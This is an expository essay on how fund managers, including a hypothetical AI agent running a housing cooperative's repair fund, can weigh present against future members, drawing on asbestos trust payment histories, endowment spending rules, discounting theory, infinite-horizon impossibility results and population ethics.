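Cancer claims are easier to predict because the number of cancers depends on how much asbestos people breathed in. Most of the other claims came from people with scarring or thickening in or around the lungs, many of whom had no impairment. How many of them filed depended on lawyers, screening campaigns and what counted as a disease. Without a medical model, forecasters usually assumed that the past ratio of non-cancer to cancer claims would continue, although it had never been stable.

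The trust's own rules also affected the number of claims, so a forecast that took the rules as fixed would have missed several rises and falls. Filings rose when the trust simplified its procedures in 1995 and dropped when it began auditing X-rays. They rose again after a 1999 legal settlement over the audits. When stricter criteria were due to apply from October 2003, claimants rushed to file under the old ones.

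In December 2001 a lawyer for the claimants told the courts that the forecasts "have always been too low." Judges Weinstein and Lifland, who supervised the trust, agreed when they approved the new schedule of values (*In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig*, 2002). But the forecast made that same year proved too high, at least up to 2005, so raising it to allow for past errors would have made it less accurate.

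Walker had warned that there could be more than 600,000 claims if large numbers of people with only minimal changes on their X-rays filed. Large numbers of them did file, and about 573,000 non-cancer claims arrived, but his preferred range had stopped at 120,000. Lederer concluded that forecasters should give more weight to outcomes that seem extreme.

By 2001 the trust was asking its consultants for a range of forecasts, though the trustees still had to choose a single payment percentage. The consultants gave eight forecasts, from 748,000 claims to 2,685,000, and the one closest to the average had only about a 17 per cent chance of being right. If the average justified a payment percentage of 5, and the mix and timing of claims were the same in every case, the lowest forecast would have justified about 9.5 per cent and the highest about 2.6.

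### Raising and cutting the percentage

In 2008, with claims running below forecast, the trust raised its payment percentage from 5 to 7.5. It also sent $334.5 million to about 225,000 people it had already paid at the lower rate, RAND reports. That year it also lost $333 million on its investments, and its assets fell from $1.78 billion to $1.0 billion.

By late 2024 the payment percentage was back down to 5.1, and the trust held about $558 million. On a mesothelioma claim valued at $350,000, a claimant received $26,250 at 7.5 per cent and $17,850 at 5.1 per cent. According to the law firm Motley Rice, the trust has now paid over $5 billion to more than a million claimants. That is ten times the highest number of claimants in the 1986 disclosure statement.

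Other trusts have adopted much of what Manville learned, starting with regular reviews. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust must reconsider its payment percentage at least every two years. It cut the percentage from 9.4 to 6.5 in July 2013 (*Payment Percentage Adjustment*, 2013) and raised it to 7.7 two years later (*Payment Percentage Adjustment*, 2015). In June 2023 it announced a cut from 8 to 7 (Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust, 2023). The trust pays individually reviewed claims at the percentage in force on the day of payment, so a processing delay can change what a person receives.

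Trustees generally need the consent of a committee for current claimants and of a representative for future ones to make such changes. McGovern (2006), in *The Evolution of Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Distribution Plans*, explains that the two sides disagree because current claimants want as much as possible now, while the representative wants to save money for people who have not yet filed. He compared ten plans negotiated over twenty years and found that limits on payments to current claimants had grown.

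One of those limits is a cap on the total a trust may pay in a year. Anyone the cap leaves unpaid goes to the front of the next year's queue. Many trusts also reserve part of the yearly total for the sickest claimants; the Kaiser trust, for example, reserves 70 per cent for cancers and severe asbestosis. A cap limits how much a trust can pay out before the trustees notice a surge in claims, without reducing anyone's percentage. If a fund pays at most 10 million a year and reviews its forecast every two years, it can pay out no more than 20 million at a mistaken rate between reviews. But the cap makes some people wait, sometimes for several years, and some claimants are dying.

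When trusts raise the percentage, they typically top up past payments, as Manville did, but they do not ask for money back when they cut it. This combination favours people who claim early. If a trust tops up every past payment after every rise, each claimant ends up with the highest percentage in force at any time from the day of payment onwards. Someone paid in 2000 benefits from every rise that someone paid in 2010 does, and perhaps from others in between, so the earlier claimant can never finish with a lower percentage. Manville's record fits this pattern. People paid 10 per cent under the 1995 process kept it, those first paid 5 per cent finished with 7.5, and by late 2024 new claimants were getting 5.1.

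Early claimants lose something by waiting for a top-up, and equal percentages have equal real value only if the schedule of values keeps up with prices. Even so, the pattern gives trustees a good reason to raise a percentage more slowly than they cut it.

### Setting a fraction for a class with no last member

An asbestos trust can plan to spend all its money by the final claim, because a finite number of people were exposed in the past. A housing cooperative serves new households indefinitely, but the formula still works if later claims shrink fast enough in present value. Suppose the repair fund of 1,000,000 earns 4 per cent a year after inflation, receives no new money and faces requests worth 100,000 a year for ever. The present value of those requests is 100,000 / 0.04, or 2.5 million, so the fund can meet 40 per cent of their value. It pays out 40,000 a year, the same as a 4 per cent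 unitrust.

If requests instead grow by 1 per cent a year, their present value is 100,000 / (0.04 − 0.01), about 3.3 million, and the fraction drops to 30 per cent. If they grow as fast as the fund's return, their present value is infinite, and the fund cannot keep paying any fixed fraction of them. The cooperative would then need money from newcomers, so an agent that runs such a fund has to forecast contributions as well as claims.

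An AI agent's forecast of membership matters even over a short period. Suppose a builder pays a housing cooperative 200,000 in compensation for damp, and the board wants every household that lives there in the next ten years to get the same amount. There are 100 households now, and the agent expects five new ones a year, so it divides the money by 150 and sets each share at 1,333. If it pays the current households at once and ten new ones arrive each year instead of five, the 100 newcomers will have to share the remaining 66,667, or 667 each.

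A reserve would have protected them. If the agent had planned for 200 households and paid 1,000 to each, it could have paid that amount at either rate of turnover. If only 150 households came, it would have 50,000 left and could send each of them another 333. Overestimating the number of households delays part of their payment, which is less harmful than underestimating it, because newcomers then lose a third of their money to earlier households that will not return it.

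The reserve needs its own rule for revision. As the ten years pass, fewer future arrivals remain to be estimated, so a reserve that was reasonable in year one is too large by year eight. The agent could compare arrivals with its forecast every two years, cut the payment as soon as arrivals exceed the forecast, and raise it only when the fund could cover the higher payment even at the faster turnover. It should record each forecast before the results are known, because a low estimate of turnover is an easy way to favour present households without saying so. Someone else could then compare the forecasts with the results, as Lederer did for Manville.

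Top-ups also depend on finding the people who are owed them. After ten years at the slower turnover, about 40 of the original 100 households will have moved out. Unless the agent keeps their new addresses, their share of the unspent reserve will go to the households that stayed.

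## How much the welfare of later members should count

An asbestos trust discounts later claims only because its money earns interest in the meantime. An agent could go further and treat later members' welfare as worth less than present members'. The discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit in 100 years counts for about 0.37 times as much as the same benefit now, and at 3 per cent about 0.05 times as much. An agent that discounts welfare at 3 per cent would rather help one household today than give the same help to nineteen households a century from now.

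### Equal weight, extra weight and a duty to leave enough

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, agreed in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save. He called discounting later generations "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, according to *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020). The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report, argued for aggressive action on climate change largely because it discounted later generations' welfare at a rate close to zero.

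One argument for giving the present extra weight is that morality lets people favour themselves and those close to them. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that each generation could therefore count its own welfare somewhat more than its descendants'. But this permission belongs to the people whose interests are at stake, and the cooperative's agent is in the position of a trustee. A trustee who holds money for two children may not favour one of them, even though a father may spend more on his own child than on a stranger's.

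Stephen Marglin, another economist, made a democratic argument in 1963 that a government should follow the preferences of the citizens it answers to, including their preferences about the future. If they want to discount heavily, officials should not overrule them. In practice, economists have rarely asked citizens what they prefer. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), researchers choose the discount rate themselves, although they could in principle survey people alive today. No survey can include people who have not been born yet. The democratic argument is weaker in the cooperative than in a nation deciding how much of its own income to save, because the repair fund is not only the present households' money.

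A third view limits what people may take now, but does not specify how much future welfare should count. The economist Robert Solow described a sustainable economy as one that gives every future generation the option of being as well off as its predecessors. Such an economy need not leave them any particular thing, like a forest or a mine. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rate of saving people would accept if they did not know which generation they belonged to. He thought they would agree on a "just savings" principle, and he rejected preferring a benefit merely because it comes sooner.

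In *Sustainability in a Risky World*, Campbell and Martin (2025) turn this third view into a constraint. Society may be as impatient as it likes, provided that welfare is not expected to fall over time. An agent following this rule would have to ensure that later households are not left worse off, but it would not have to make today's households go without so that richer, later ones could become richer still.

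### Tobin's rule for endowments

University trustees have long had a version of that duty. James Tobin, a Yale economist, called them "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present" in a 1974 paper that Campbell (2022) quotes in *Sustainable Spending and Portfolio Choice*. Tobin's trustees assume that the university will last forever and want to know how much they can spend each year without ever having to cut back. They may spend an amount that lets the existing endowment keep supporting its current activities, but the university needs new gifts to pay for new ones.

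The rule depends on choosing the right measure of inflation, as Birkeland, Carr and Lavin found in *The impact of inflation on endowment assets*. In 2012 the University of South Dakota's foundation held about 162 million dollars and expected to earn 6.85 per cent a year. It paid 4.8 per cent to the university and 2 per cent in administrative fees. If costs rose by 2.95 per cent a year, as in one forecast for higher education, the fund would lose about 3 per cent of its real value in the first year. To prevent this, the foundation would need about 4.9 million dollars a year in gifts or would have to cut the payout to about 1.8 per cent. Under a forecast for consumer prices, it would need only about 4 million a year in gifts.

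Avery, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Endowment Spending Rules*, studied the tax filings of 187 private American colleges from 2008 to 2022. On average, the colleges spent 5.1 per cent of their endowments each year, earned 7.3 per cent on investments and received gifts worth another 3.3 per cent. Their costs rose by about 2.5 per cent a year. After spending, investment returns alone would have grown the endowments by about 2.2 per cent a year, slightly too little to satisfy Tobin's rule, but gifts made them grow much faster than costs.

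Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, rejected Tobin's reasoning in 1990. *The Coming Showdown Over University Endowments* (Waldeck, 2009) sets out his objections and adds evidence for one of them, that future students will probably be richer than today's. Even a pessimistic projection showed American income per head more than doubling by 2080. Future graduates will also make gifts, and demand for what a university offers may fall, which would justify some discounting of later spending. Hansmann's most basic objection is that a university that saves a dollar assumes the dollar will do more good invested in shares and bonds than spent on teaching or research. *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University* (Hoxby, 2014) quotes a passage in which Hansmann finds better reasons for endowments, such as surviving bad years and protecting intellectual freedom.

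The duty to leave enough for later members still stands despite these objections, but they undermine the idea that keeping the fund level fulfils it. That idea was already doubtful, because a cooperative could keep its fund level by skipping repairs.

Uncertain returns make Tobin's rule easier to abuse. Suppose bonds pay 1 per cent after inflation and shares are expected to return 6. If the rule lets the agent spend the expected return, it can spend 3.5 per cent of a fund split equally between the two, or 6 per cent of a fund entirely in shares. The agent can therefore raise today's spending by taking more risk, and later members bear most of the losses if the shares do badly. Campbell, reporting work with Roman Sigalov, shows that an impatient institution under such a rule takes more risk as safe interest rates fall. In the standard model without the rule, the safe rate has no effect on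 risk-taking.

Keeping welfare constant over time, instead of expected spending, removes that incentive. In Campbell and Martin's model, if markets have no sudden jumps and the fund holds the best mix of assets, sustainable spending is exactly halfway between the safe return and the fund's expected return. With a safe return of 1 per cent and an expected return of 5 per cent, the fund can spend 3 per cent a year. It then grows by an average of 2 per cent a year, which compensates later generations for the wider range of outcomes they face.

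### The Ramsey formula

Later members may be richer, so an extra 100 may do them less good even if their welfare counts in full. The Ramsey formula keeps this reason for discounting money apart from any discount on welfare:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which the agent should discount small monetary benefits, δ is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts welfare itself, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. An extra 100 does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

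To derive the formula, suppose an extra unit of money adds c^−η to the welfare of someone who consumes c. After t years of growth at rate g, consumption is e^(gt) times as high, so the extra unit does e^(−ηgt) times as much good. The discount on welfare multiplies this by e^(−δt). The product is e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the money is discounted at a rate of δ + ηg.

An agent that gives everyone's welfare equal weight therefore sets δ to zero but may still discount money. With η at 2 and consumption growth (g) at 1.5 per cent, it uses a rate of 3 per cent. If later households will be poorer, g is negative, and money for them counts for more than money now. Each household's own income matters because a forecast that the country will grow richer is of little use for a building whose newcomers are increasingly poor.

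The choice of δ strongly affects spending. The table uses the same savings model as Campbell and Martin, but without risk. It assumes a fund of 1,000,000 that earns 4 per cent after inflation and receives no new money. The fund's only members are the people who live off it, and η is 2.

| δ | Spending at the start | Yearly change | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 | +2% | 54,000 | 148,000 |
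| 1% | 25,000 | +1.5% | 53,000 | 112,000 |
| 3% | 35,000 | +0.5% | 45,000 | 58,000 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 6% | 50,000 | −1% | 30,000 | 18,000 |

Weighting everyone's welfare equally (a δ of zero) pays members a century from now more than seven times as much as the first members, because each unit saved grows so much in the meantime. Tobin's rule corresponds to a δ of 4 per cent here. Campbell and Martin's constraint rules out only the last row.

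The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected that Ramsey's principle can require the present generation to save too much. As η falls towards 1, initial spending in the first row falls towards nothing. Each later generation faces the same calculation and also saves nearly everything. Koopmans concluded that one cannot decide how much weight to give the future without looking at the available returns, since too much weight "does nobody any good". The sustainability constraint accounts for those returns, which is its main advantage over a rule that always sets δ to zero.

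### The chance that the group will end

Some of what people call discounting only allows for the chance that a benefit never arrives. If a cooperative has a 1 per cent chance of closing each year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 years. A benefit that depends on the cooperative's survival therefore gets the same weight as it would with a rate of pure time preference (δ) of 1 per cent, but the chance of closing is a forecast that better evidence can correct.

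*Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) compares this risk to the risk that a borrower defaults, and recommends including it in the estimate of what a project will deliver rather than in the discount rate. If a developer demolishes the building, a new roof is lost but the cash in the repair fund still goes to somebody, so an AI agent should reduce the expected benefit of the roof without applying the same reduction to the cash. Neglecting repairs could also make closure more likely, and an agent that includes the risk in a fixed δ will overlook that effect.

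A household's chance of leaving does not justify any discount of this kind, because the next household gets the same good from the roof.

When the chance of closure is uncertain, the effective discount rate falls with time. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent. A benefit in 100 years then has a weight of about 0.57, compared with 0.37 for a known risk of 1 per cent. If the cooperative still exists after a century, the low risk was probably the true one, so a lower rate from then on is reasonable.

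### Groups that never end

A trust deed or a cooperative's rules may set no end date. If later welfare also counts in full, the agent has to compare infinite lists of outcomes. Let x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) give the welfare of each generation, with every value between 0 and 1. Anonymity requires that the evaluation stay the same when generations swap welfare levels. The theorems below need this condition only for swaps among finitely many generations. The strong Pareto principle requires that x rank above another list y if x is better for at least one generation and worse for none.

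Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking of such streams can satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity together. Continuity means that if streams at least as good as x can be found arbitrarily close to y, then y is also at least as good as x. The distance between two streams is the largest gap between them for any generation.

To see why, suppose the welfare levels of the generations after the first include every fraction between 0 and 1. The first generation gets 1 in stream x and 0 in stream y, and everyone else gets the same in both, so x is better by Pareto. Now rearrange x. Give the first generation 0.01, give 0.02 to the generation that had 0.01, and so on, until the generation that had 0.99 gets 1. By anonymity, the new stream is exactly as good as x, yet everyone is within 0.01 of what they get in y. Smaller steps make this gap as small as we like. Continuity then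 implies that y is at least as good as x, which contradicts Pareto.

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no function can assign a number to every stream while satisfying anonymity and strong Pareto, even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1.

To see why, assign each generation a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction is used. For any number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that gives a generation 1 if its fraction is below r and 0 otherwise. Raise one more generation from 0 to 1 to get a better stream, y(r). There is then a gap between the numbers for x(r) and y(r). For any s above r, infinitely many more generations get 1 in x(s) than in x(r), so x(s) also ranks above y(r) by anonymity and Pareto. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. But every gap contains a fraction, and there are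 too few fractions for each possible r to have a different one.

Rankings without numbers do exist, as Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980. However, William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) showed that nobody can write down a complete one that satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. Lauwers proved that any such ranking would yield a "non-Ramsey set", an object whose existence mathematicians can only establish with the axiom of choice, a principle that asserts that certain sets exist without giving any way to construct them. (The name honours the same Frank Ramsey.)

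In a sketch of Zame's argument, a fair coin sets each generation's welfare to 0 or 1 in two separate streams. If a ranking has an explicit description, there is ordinarily a definite probability that it places the first stream above the second. Swapping finitely many generations cannot change which stream ranks higher, so by a theorem in probability, this probability must be 0 or 1. The second stream is equally likely to rank above the first, so both probabilities must be 0, and almost all streams tie. But changing one generation's welfare from 0 to 1 must improve a stream, and it turns one typical stream into another, so typical streams cannot all tie.

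Weakening the Pareto condition helps in some cases. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reports that a numerical function remains impossible if the condition applies only to changes that benefit infinitely many generations, but can exist if it applies only when everyone gains. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, consider an intermediate version, which applies when a change harms nobody and benefits all but finitely many generations.

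They prove that a function exists exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, which continue forever in both directions. Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 pass this test. The numbers between 0 and 1 fail because they include …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. When the levels fail the test, no complete ranking with these properties can be constructed either.

For whole-number scores, Dubey and Laguzzi's function ranks a stream higher if fewer generations have the lowest score. It breaks ties by counting the second-lowest score, and so on, but stops at the lowest score that occurs infinitely often. It therefore ranks a stream that alternates forever between 1 and 10 no higher than one that stays at 1, a result few households would accept.

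### Ways out, and what a finite horizon solves

The best-known way around this problem is the overtaking criterion, which *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) credits to von Weizsäcker (1965). It adds up welfare year by year and ranks stream x above stream y if x's running total eventually stays above y's. The criterion satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, but leaves some streams unranked. For example, if x starts 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and y starts 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, and both patterns continue, neither is ranked above the other because the stream with the higher total changes every year.

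Graciela Chichilnisky proposed ranking outcomes by a discounted sum of welfare plus a measure of welfare in the very long run, so that neither the present nor the distant future decides everything. Her criterion gives up anonymity and can leave an agent without a best plan. Suppose the agent can spend heavily now and switch to saving later, and switching at any date secures the same long-run level of welfare. Delaying the switch by a year always raises the discounted sum, but never switching loses the long-run welfare.

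Maximin ranks streams by the welfare of their worst-off generation. It treats all dates alike but ignores gains to every other generation. It would forbid a poor first generation from saving anything, even if a small sacrifice would make all later ones rich.

Rank-discounting, from Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim, orders generations from worst off to best off and gives less weight to those ranked higher. Later generations therefore get less weight if welfare rises over time, as with ordinary discounting, and more if they are worse off. An agent could apply this rule to cohorts of households without treating the date a household joined as a reason in itself to change its weight. But the method works fully only for welfare streams that can be ordered this way, which excludes a stream that falls forever towards a level it never reaches, because it has no worst-off generation.

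The impossibility results do not apply when the number of generations is fixed and finite. Adding up everyone's welfare then satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, and the sum has an explicit formula. These problems therefore don't arise for a building with a hundred years left. They also don't arise for a building with no fixed end but a constant chance of closing each year, provided that welfare has an upper limit, because the expected total is then finite.

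A finite horizon doesn't resolve the ethical disagreement or Koopmans's worry. If an agent values each unit of money equally whoever gets it, and the fund earns 4 per cent a year, the agent would save the whole fund for the last cohort, because 100 spent today does less good than the roughly 5,000 it would become in a century. A finite horizon also doesn't settle how to compare plans in which different numbers of people join.

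### Members who differ in patience

Even households that all expect to stay may disagree about waiting. Suppose one member values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now, and another values it at 0.5. An agent that weights them equally would use the average, 0.7. If the group can have a shared benefit of 1 now or 1.3 next year, the agent would choose 1 now, because the later benefit is worth only 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91.

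If both options are ten years further away, the average weight is about 0.175 for year 10 and 0.157 for year 11. The later option is then worth about 0.204 and the earlier one about 0.175, so the group plans to wait for 1.3. When year 10 comes, the group faces the original choice again and takes 1.

Neither member has changed their mind, since the patient one always prefers to wait and the impatient one never does. In year 0, though, the impatient member cares so little about year 10 that they supply only about 0.3 per cent of the group's weight on that year. When year 10 arrives, they again supply half of it. The falling rate resembles the one for an uncertain risk of closure, but here nobody has learned anything that would justify it. A long-term maintenance contract could stop the reversal, but it would bind the group to the plan it made in year 0.

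Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that a group's preferences can be time-inconsistent even when its members are weighted unequally. If members share a common stream of benefits but discount it at different constant rates, any collective preference that respects unanimous preferences must be either time-inconsistent or dictatorial, meaning that it follows a single member's discount rate.

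If the group uses the same rule every year and never reverses a plan, it must discount by one constant factor. Suppose the patient member's yearly factor is 0.9, the impatient member's is 0.5, and the group uses the average, 0.7. The group is offered a gain of 48 now, a loss of 140 next year and a gain of 100 the year after. The patient member values this at 48 − 126 + 81, or 3, and the impatient one at 48 − 70 + 25, also 3. At the group's factor, the offer is worth 48 − 98 + 49, or −1, so the agent refuses something that both members want. One can construct a similar offer for any factor that is not some member's own.

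Several replies to Jackson and Yariv relax one of their assumptions. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) objects that they assume fixed weights and a common, indivisible stream of benefits. If the benefits are private, the agent can give the impatient member more early on and the patient one more later. This works for benefits that can be divided, such as cash rebates, but not for shared ones, such as a roof.

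*Decreasing Impatience* (2021) requires unanimity only for choices between single dated rewards. If the group's choices must also be time consistent and depend only on how members view the dates being compared, the group must use a geometric mean of the members' discount factors. With equal weights, the mean of 0.9 and 0.5 is about 0.67. The group then always chooses 1 over 1.3 but still refuses the three-year offer.

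Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal argued in 2018 that the group can stay consistent if its rule can depend on the date. The group would keep the weights it set in year 0, so by year 10 the impatient member would have almost no say. If its membership changes, it would also be applying weights set partly by people who have left.

Such an agent also needs a memory. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, report Silviu Pitis's argument that combining people with different discount factors generally requires a "non-Markovian" reward, one that depends on the history as well as the present situation. The value formula in Benthall and Shekman's checklist, with its single β and its reward for the current step, cannot represent this unless the designer adds the relevant history to the description of the situation. For decisions about when to stop, *On time-consistent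 equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) instead has the planner look for a policy that it will still want to follow later.

In 2018, Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke included future generations' preferences in the planner's decision. If every individual in every generation prefers a choice, the planner must prefer it too, and the planner must not ignore anyone. Under these conditions, a planner can discount at one constant rate without making anyone a dictator. If the horizon is long enough, the planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual.

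The reason is that people who live later give full weight to benefits that arrive in their own time. Suppose every cohort discounts by 0.9 and the planner uses 0.95. The planner's valuation then equals the first cohort's valuation, plus 0.05 times that of the next year's cohort, plus 0.0475 times that of the one after, and so on. With a planner's factor below 0.9, the weights on later cohorts would be negative, so the planner would rate an option lower because those cohorts valued it. In the two-member example, a factor of 0.95 makes the group wait for 1.3 both now and in year 10, and accept the three-year offer.

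Feng and Ke's result gives an agent a reason to be more patient than the members it can survey, without assuming that everyone counts equally, but it doesn't determine how much more patient. In the example, all later cohorts together get only as much weight as the first. A planner's factor of 0.99 would give them nine times as much, and both factors satisfy the theorem. The planner also has to make an assumption about the preferences of people who do not yet exist, which the households the choice will affect cannot check.

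## When the agent's choice decides who joins and how many

The comparisons so far have mostly held membership fixed. Two plans might give a cohort different amounts, but the cohort existed under both, so the agent could check who gained and who lost. The Pareto principle depends on that check. When the cooperative's agent is deciding whether to build fifty more flats, fifty households are members under one plan but not the other. The membership rule, "every household that holds a flat", doesn't settle whether to count those households, because they hold flats only if the agent builds them.

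### Total, average and critical level

Suppose each of the 100 current households has a welfare of 10, on a scale where zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. (For simplicity, a household counts as one person.) The new flats would add 50 households and crowd the building, leaving all 150 at 8.

Economists and philosophers have three main formulas for comparing groups of different sizes. With n members, uᵢ for the welfare of member i, and μ for average welfare, they are:

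Total: W = u₁ + … + uₙ = nμ

Average: W = μ

Critical level: W = (u₁ − α) + … + (uₙ − α) = n(μ − α)

The critical level α is the welfare at which adding one person, with no effect on anyone else, makes things neither better nor worse. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, point out that the total and average formulas also have critical levels. For the total formula it is always zero, and for the average formula it is the average welfare before the person is added.

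| Principle | Stay at 100 | Grow to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |
| Critical level of 5 | 500 | 450 |

The result in the third row depends on α. The newcomers add 50 × (8 − α) and the incumbents lose 200, so growth scores higher than not growing if α is below 4 and lower if it is above 4. The right α can't be determined by measuring the members' welfare, and whoever sets it at 3 or at 5 in effect decides about the flats.

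### The population paradoxes

Each formula has consequences that few people accept. The philosopher Derek Parfit named the best-known one the repugnant conclusion. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg, 2019) quotes his claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there must be a much larger population that would be better, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". The total principle implies this conclusion. For example, it ranks 100 people with a welfare level of 10 below 10,001 people with a welfare level of 0.1.

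A positive critical level α blocks this, because adding anyone with welfare below α lowers the total. But Arrhenius (2000) showed in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that it also leads to what he called the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. If α is 5, adding one person at −1 lowers the total by 6 and adding seven people at 4 lowers it by 7, so the first option ranks higher. Ranking outcomes by average welfare has the same fault. Starting from 100 people at 10, adding ten people at 8 lowers the average to 9.82, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9.89.

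Compromises between total and average welfare have not escaped this problem. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a function that grows with population size, but more and more slowly. Arrhenius tested the proposal on a population of one person at 100. With one plausible setting, adding one person at −1 scores higher (about 94) than adding two people at +1 (about 92).

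Blackorby and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. No principle can avoid both conclusions, never count adding a life not worth living as an improvement, keep its ranking independent of how well off unaffected people are, and also satisfy some basic conditions such as anonymity and strong Pareto.

An agent would soon run into problems without the last requirement. In one of their examples, a parent can either spend money on a disabled child or have a second child and spend it on that one. If the average principle is applied to everyone who ever lives, which choice it favors can depend on whether Euclid had a good life. Likewise, an agent that averaged over everyone who had ever lived in the building would need to know how happy the households of the 1950s were before it could rank two plans for next year.

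Blackorby and colleagues keep this independence, choose a positive critical level and accept the sadistic conclusion. They add that the sadistic conclusion will not affect the final choice if some available option gives people an average welfare above the critical level, because such an option then ranks highest under the formula. In *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) describes choosing among such theories as choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) also finds that compromises are necessary.

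Parfit's non-identity problem, from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, arises because policies affect which people exist. They change when couples meet and have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Suppose one generation uses up its natural resources, and people two centuries later have lives that are worth living but poorer than lives would have been under conservation. None of these people is worse off because of the policy, since conservation would have led to other people being born, so it is hard to say whom the policy harmed. Blackorby and colleagues answer with anonymity, the principle that if the same number of people live either way, only the levels of welfare matter. On that principle, the policy made things worse.

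There is a second answer when a membership rule defines the group. A household living in the building in eighty years will have a claim on the repair fund because it holds a flat. The agent can neglect that claim even if it doesn't know who will be in the household, or whether they would have been born if the roof had been sound.

### Joining a group is not being born

The fifty households that might move into the new flats already exist and live elsewhere. Suppose each would have a welfare of 6 if it stayed there. Growth then raises each newcomer's welfare by 2, a total gain of 100, and lowers the incumbents' total welfare by 200. Total welfare across all 150 households is 1,300 without the new flats and 1,200 with them.

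The total within the group favored the flats because it counted the newcomers' full 8 as a gain, as if they hadn't existed before joining. Once the agent counts everyone, all three principles favor the plan without the flats. The average is 8.67 without the flats and 8 with them, and the scores with a critical level of 5 are 550 and 450. The same people exist under both plans, so the population paradoxes don't arise.

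If w is a newcomer's welfare outside the group, joining adds 8 − w. This has the same form as the critical-level formula, with w in place of α, and the break-even point is again 4. But w is a fact about an applicant, which the agent can investigate by looking at rents, overcrowding or the distance to work, while α is a judgement about the value of extra lives. Evidence can therefore partly answer the admission question, but an agent that treats it as a problem in population ethics replaces it with a question that philosophers have not settled.

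The evidence will be rough, because applicants have a reason to make their present homes sound worse than they are. A move may also benefit whoever takes over the flat that the newcomer leaves. Giving priority to people who are badly off also changes the break-even point. If the agent adds up the square roots of welfare, so that a gain counts for more the less someone has, growth is worthwhile for newcomers with an outside welfare of up to about 4.7.

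*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses a similar baseline for people who work with an algorithm. A system achieves "uplift" if every type of user can expect a better result with it than alone. This test is much stricter than requiring a higher total. The new flats fail it because every incumbent loses 2, and they would still fail it if the newcomers came from much worse homes.

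Population ethics proper concerns choices that affect births. Building fifty flats today will change who is born over the next century, if only because some neighbours will marry, but it will probably hardly change how many people are born. The agent therefore faces the non-identity problem but can mostly ignore the rest of population ethics. It can't do so when a national fund pays for fertility treatment or child benefits, or when a policy affects whether humanity survives, because these choices can also change how many people exist. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI powerful enough to shape the whole economy. It contrasts an AI that maximises total welfare, which leads to the repugnant conclusion, with one that maximises average welfare regardless of how many people there are. People who would otherwise never exist have no outside welfare, so the agent cannot substitute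 w for α here.

Even then, the choice between principles can matter less than it appears. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that the average principle converges to a critical-level principle when a large enough population is unaffected by the choice. Suppose the cooperative is in a city of a million other people with a welfare of 6, and the fifty new members would be additional people. Each new member would change the citywide average almost exactly in proportion to how far their welfare is above or below 6, so averaging over the whole city gives nearly the same ranking as a critical level of 6. Averaging over the building alone would have set the threshold at 10.

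### Whether incumbents should decide admission

Current members have a good claim to control entry because they bear the crowding, they know the building, and many have paid charges for years. Open entry can also destroy what makes a group worth joining. Suppose each newcomer lowers every member's welfare by 0.04, which fits the fall from 10 to 8 with fifty newcomers, and there are plenty of applicants whose welfare elsewhere is 2. If anyone may join, people will keep coming until welfare in the building also falls to 2.

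| Admission rule | Newcomers | Welfare of each member | Incumbents' loss | Newcomers' gain | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents maximise their own welfare | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No incumbent may lose more than 1 | 25 | 9 | 100 | 175 | +75 |
| Highest total for everyone | 50 | 8 | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Open door | 200 | 2 | 800 | 0 | −800 |

The open-door rule is by far the worst in the table. None of the 200 newcomers gains anything, because each ignores the crowding they impose on the rest.

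The first row shows the problem with letting the incumbents decide. They bear all of the loss that the table counts against growth and receive none of the gain. If they vote in their own interest, they will refuse even the first newcomer, who would gain nearly 8 while they lose a total of 4. Other households also help pay for the building. The rule perpetuates itself, because each admitted newcomer becomes an incumbent with the same reason to refuse the next applicant.

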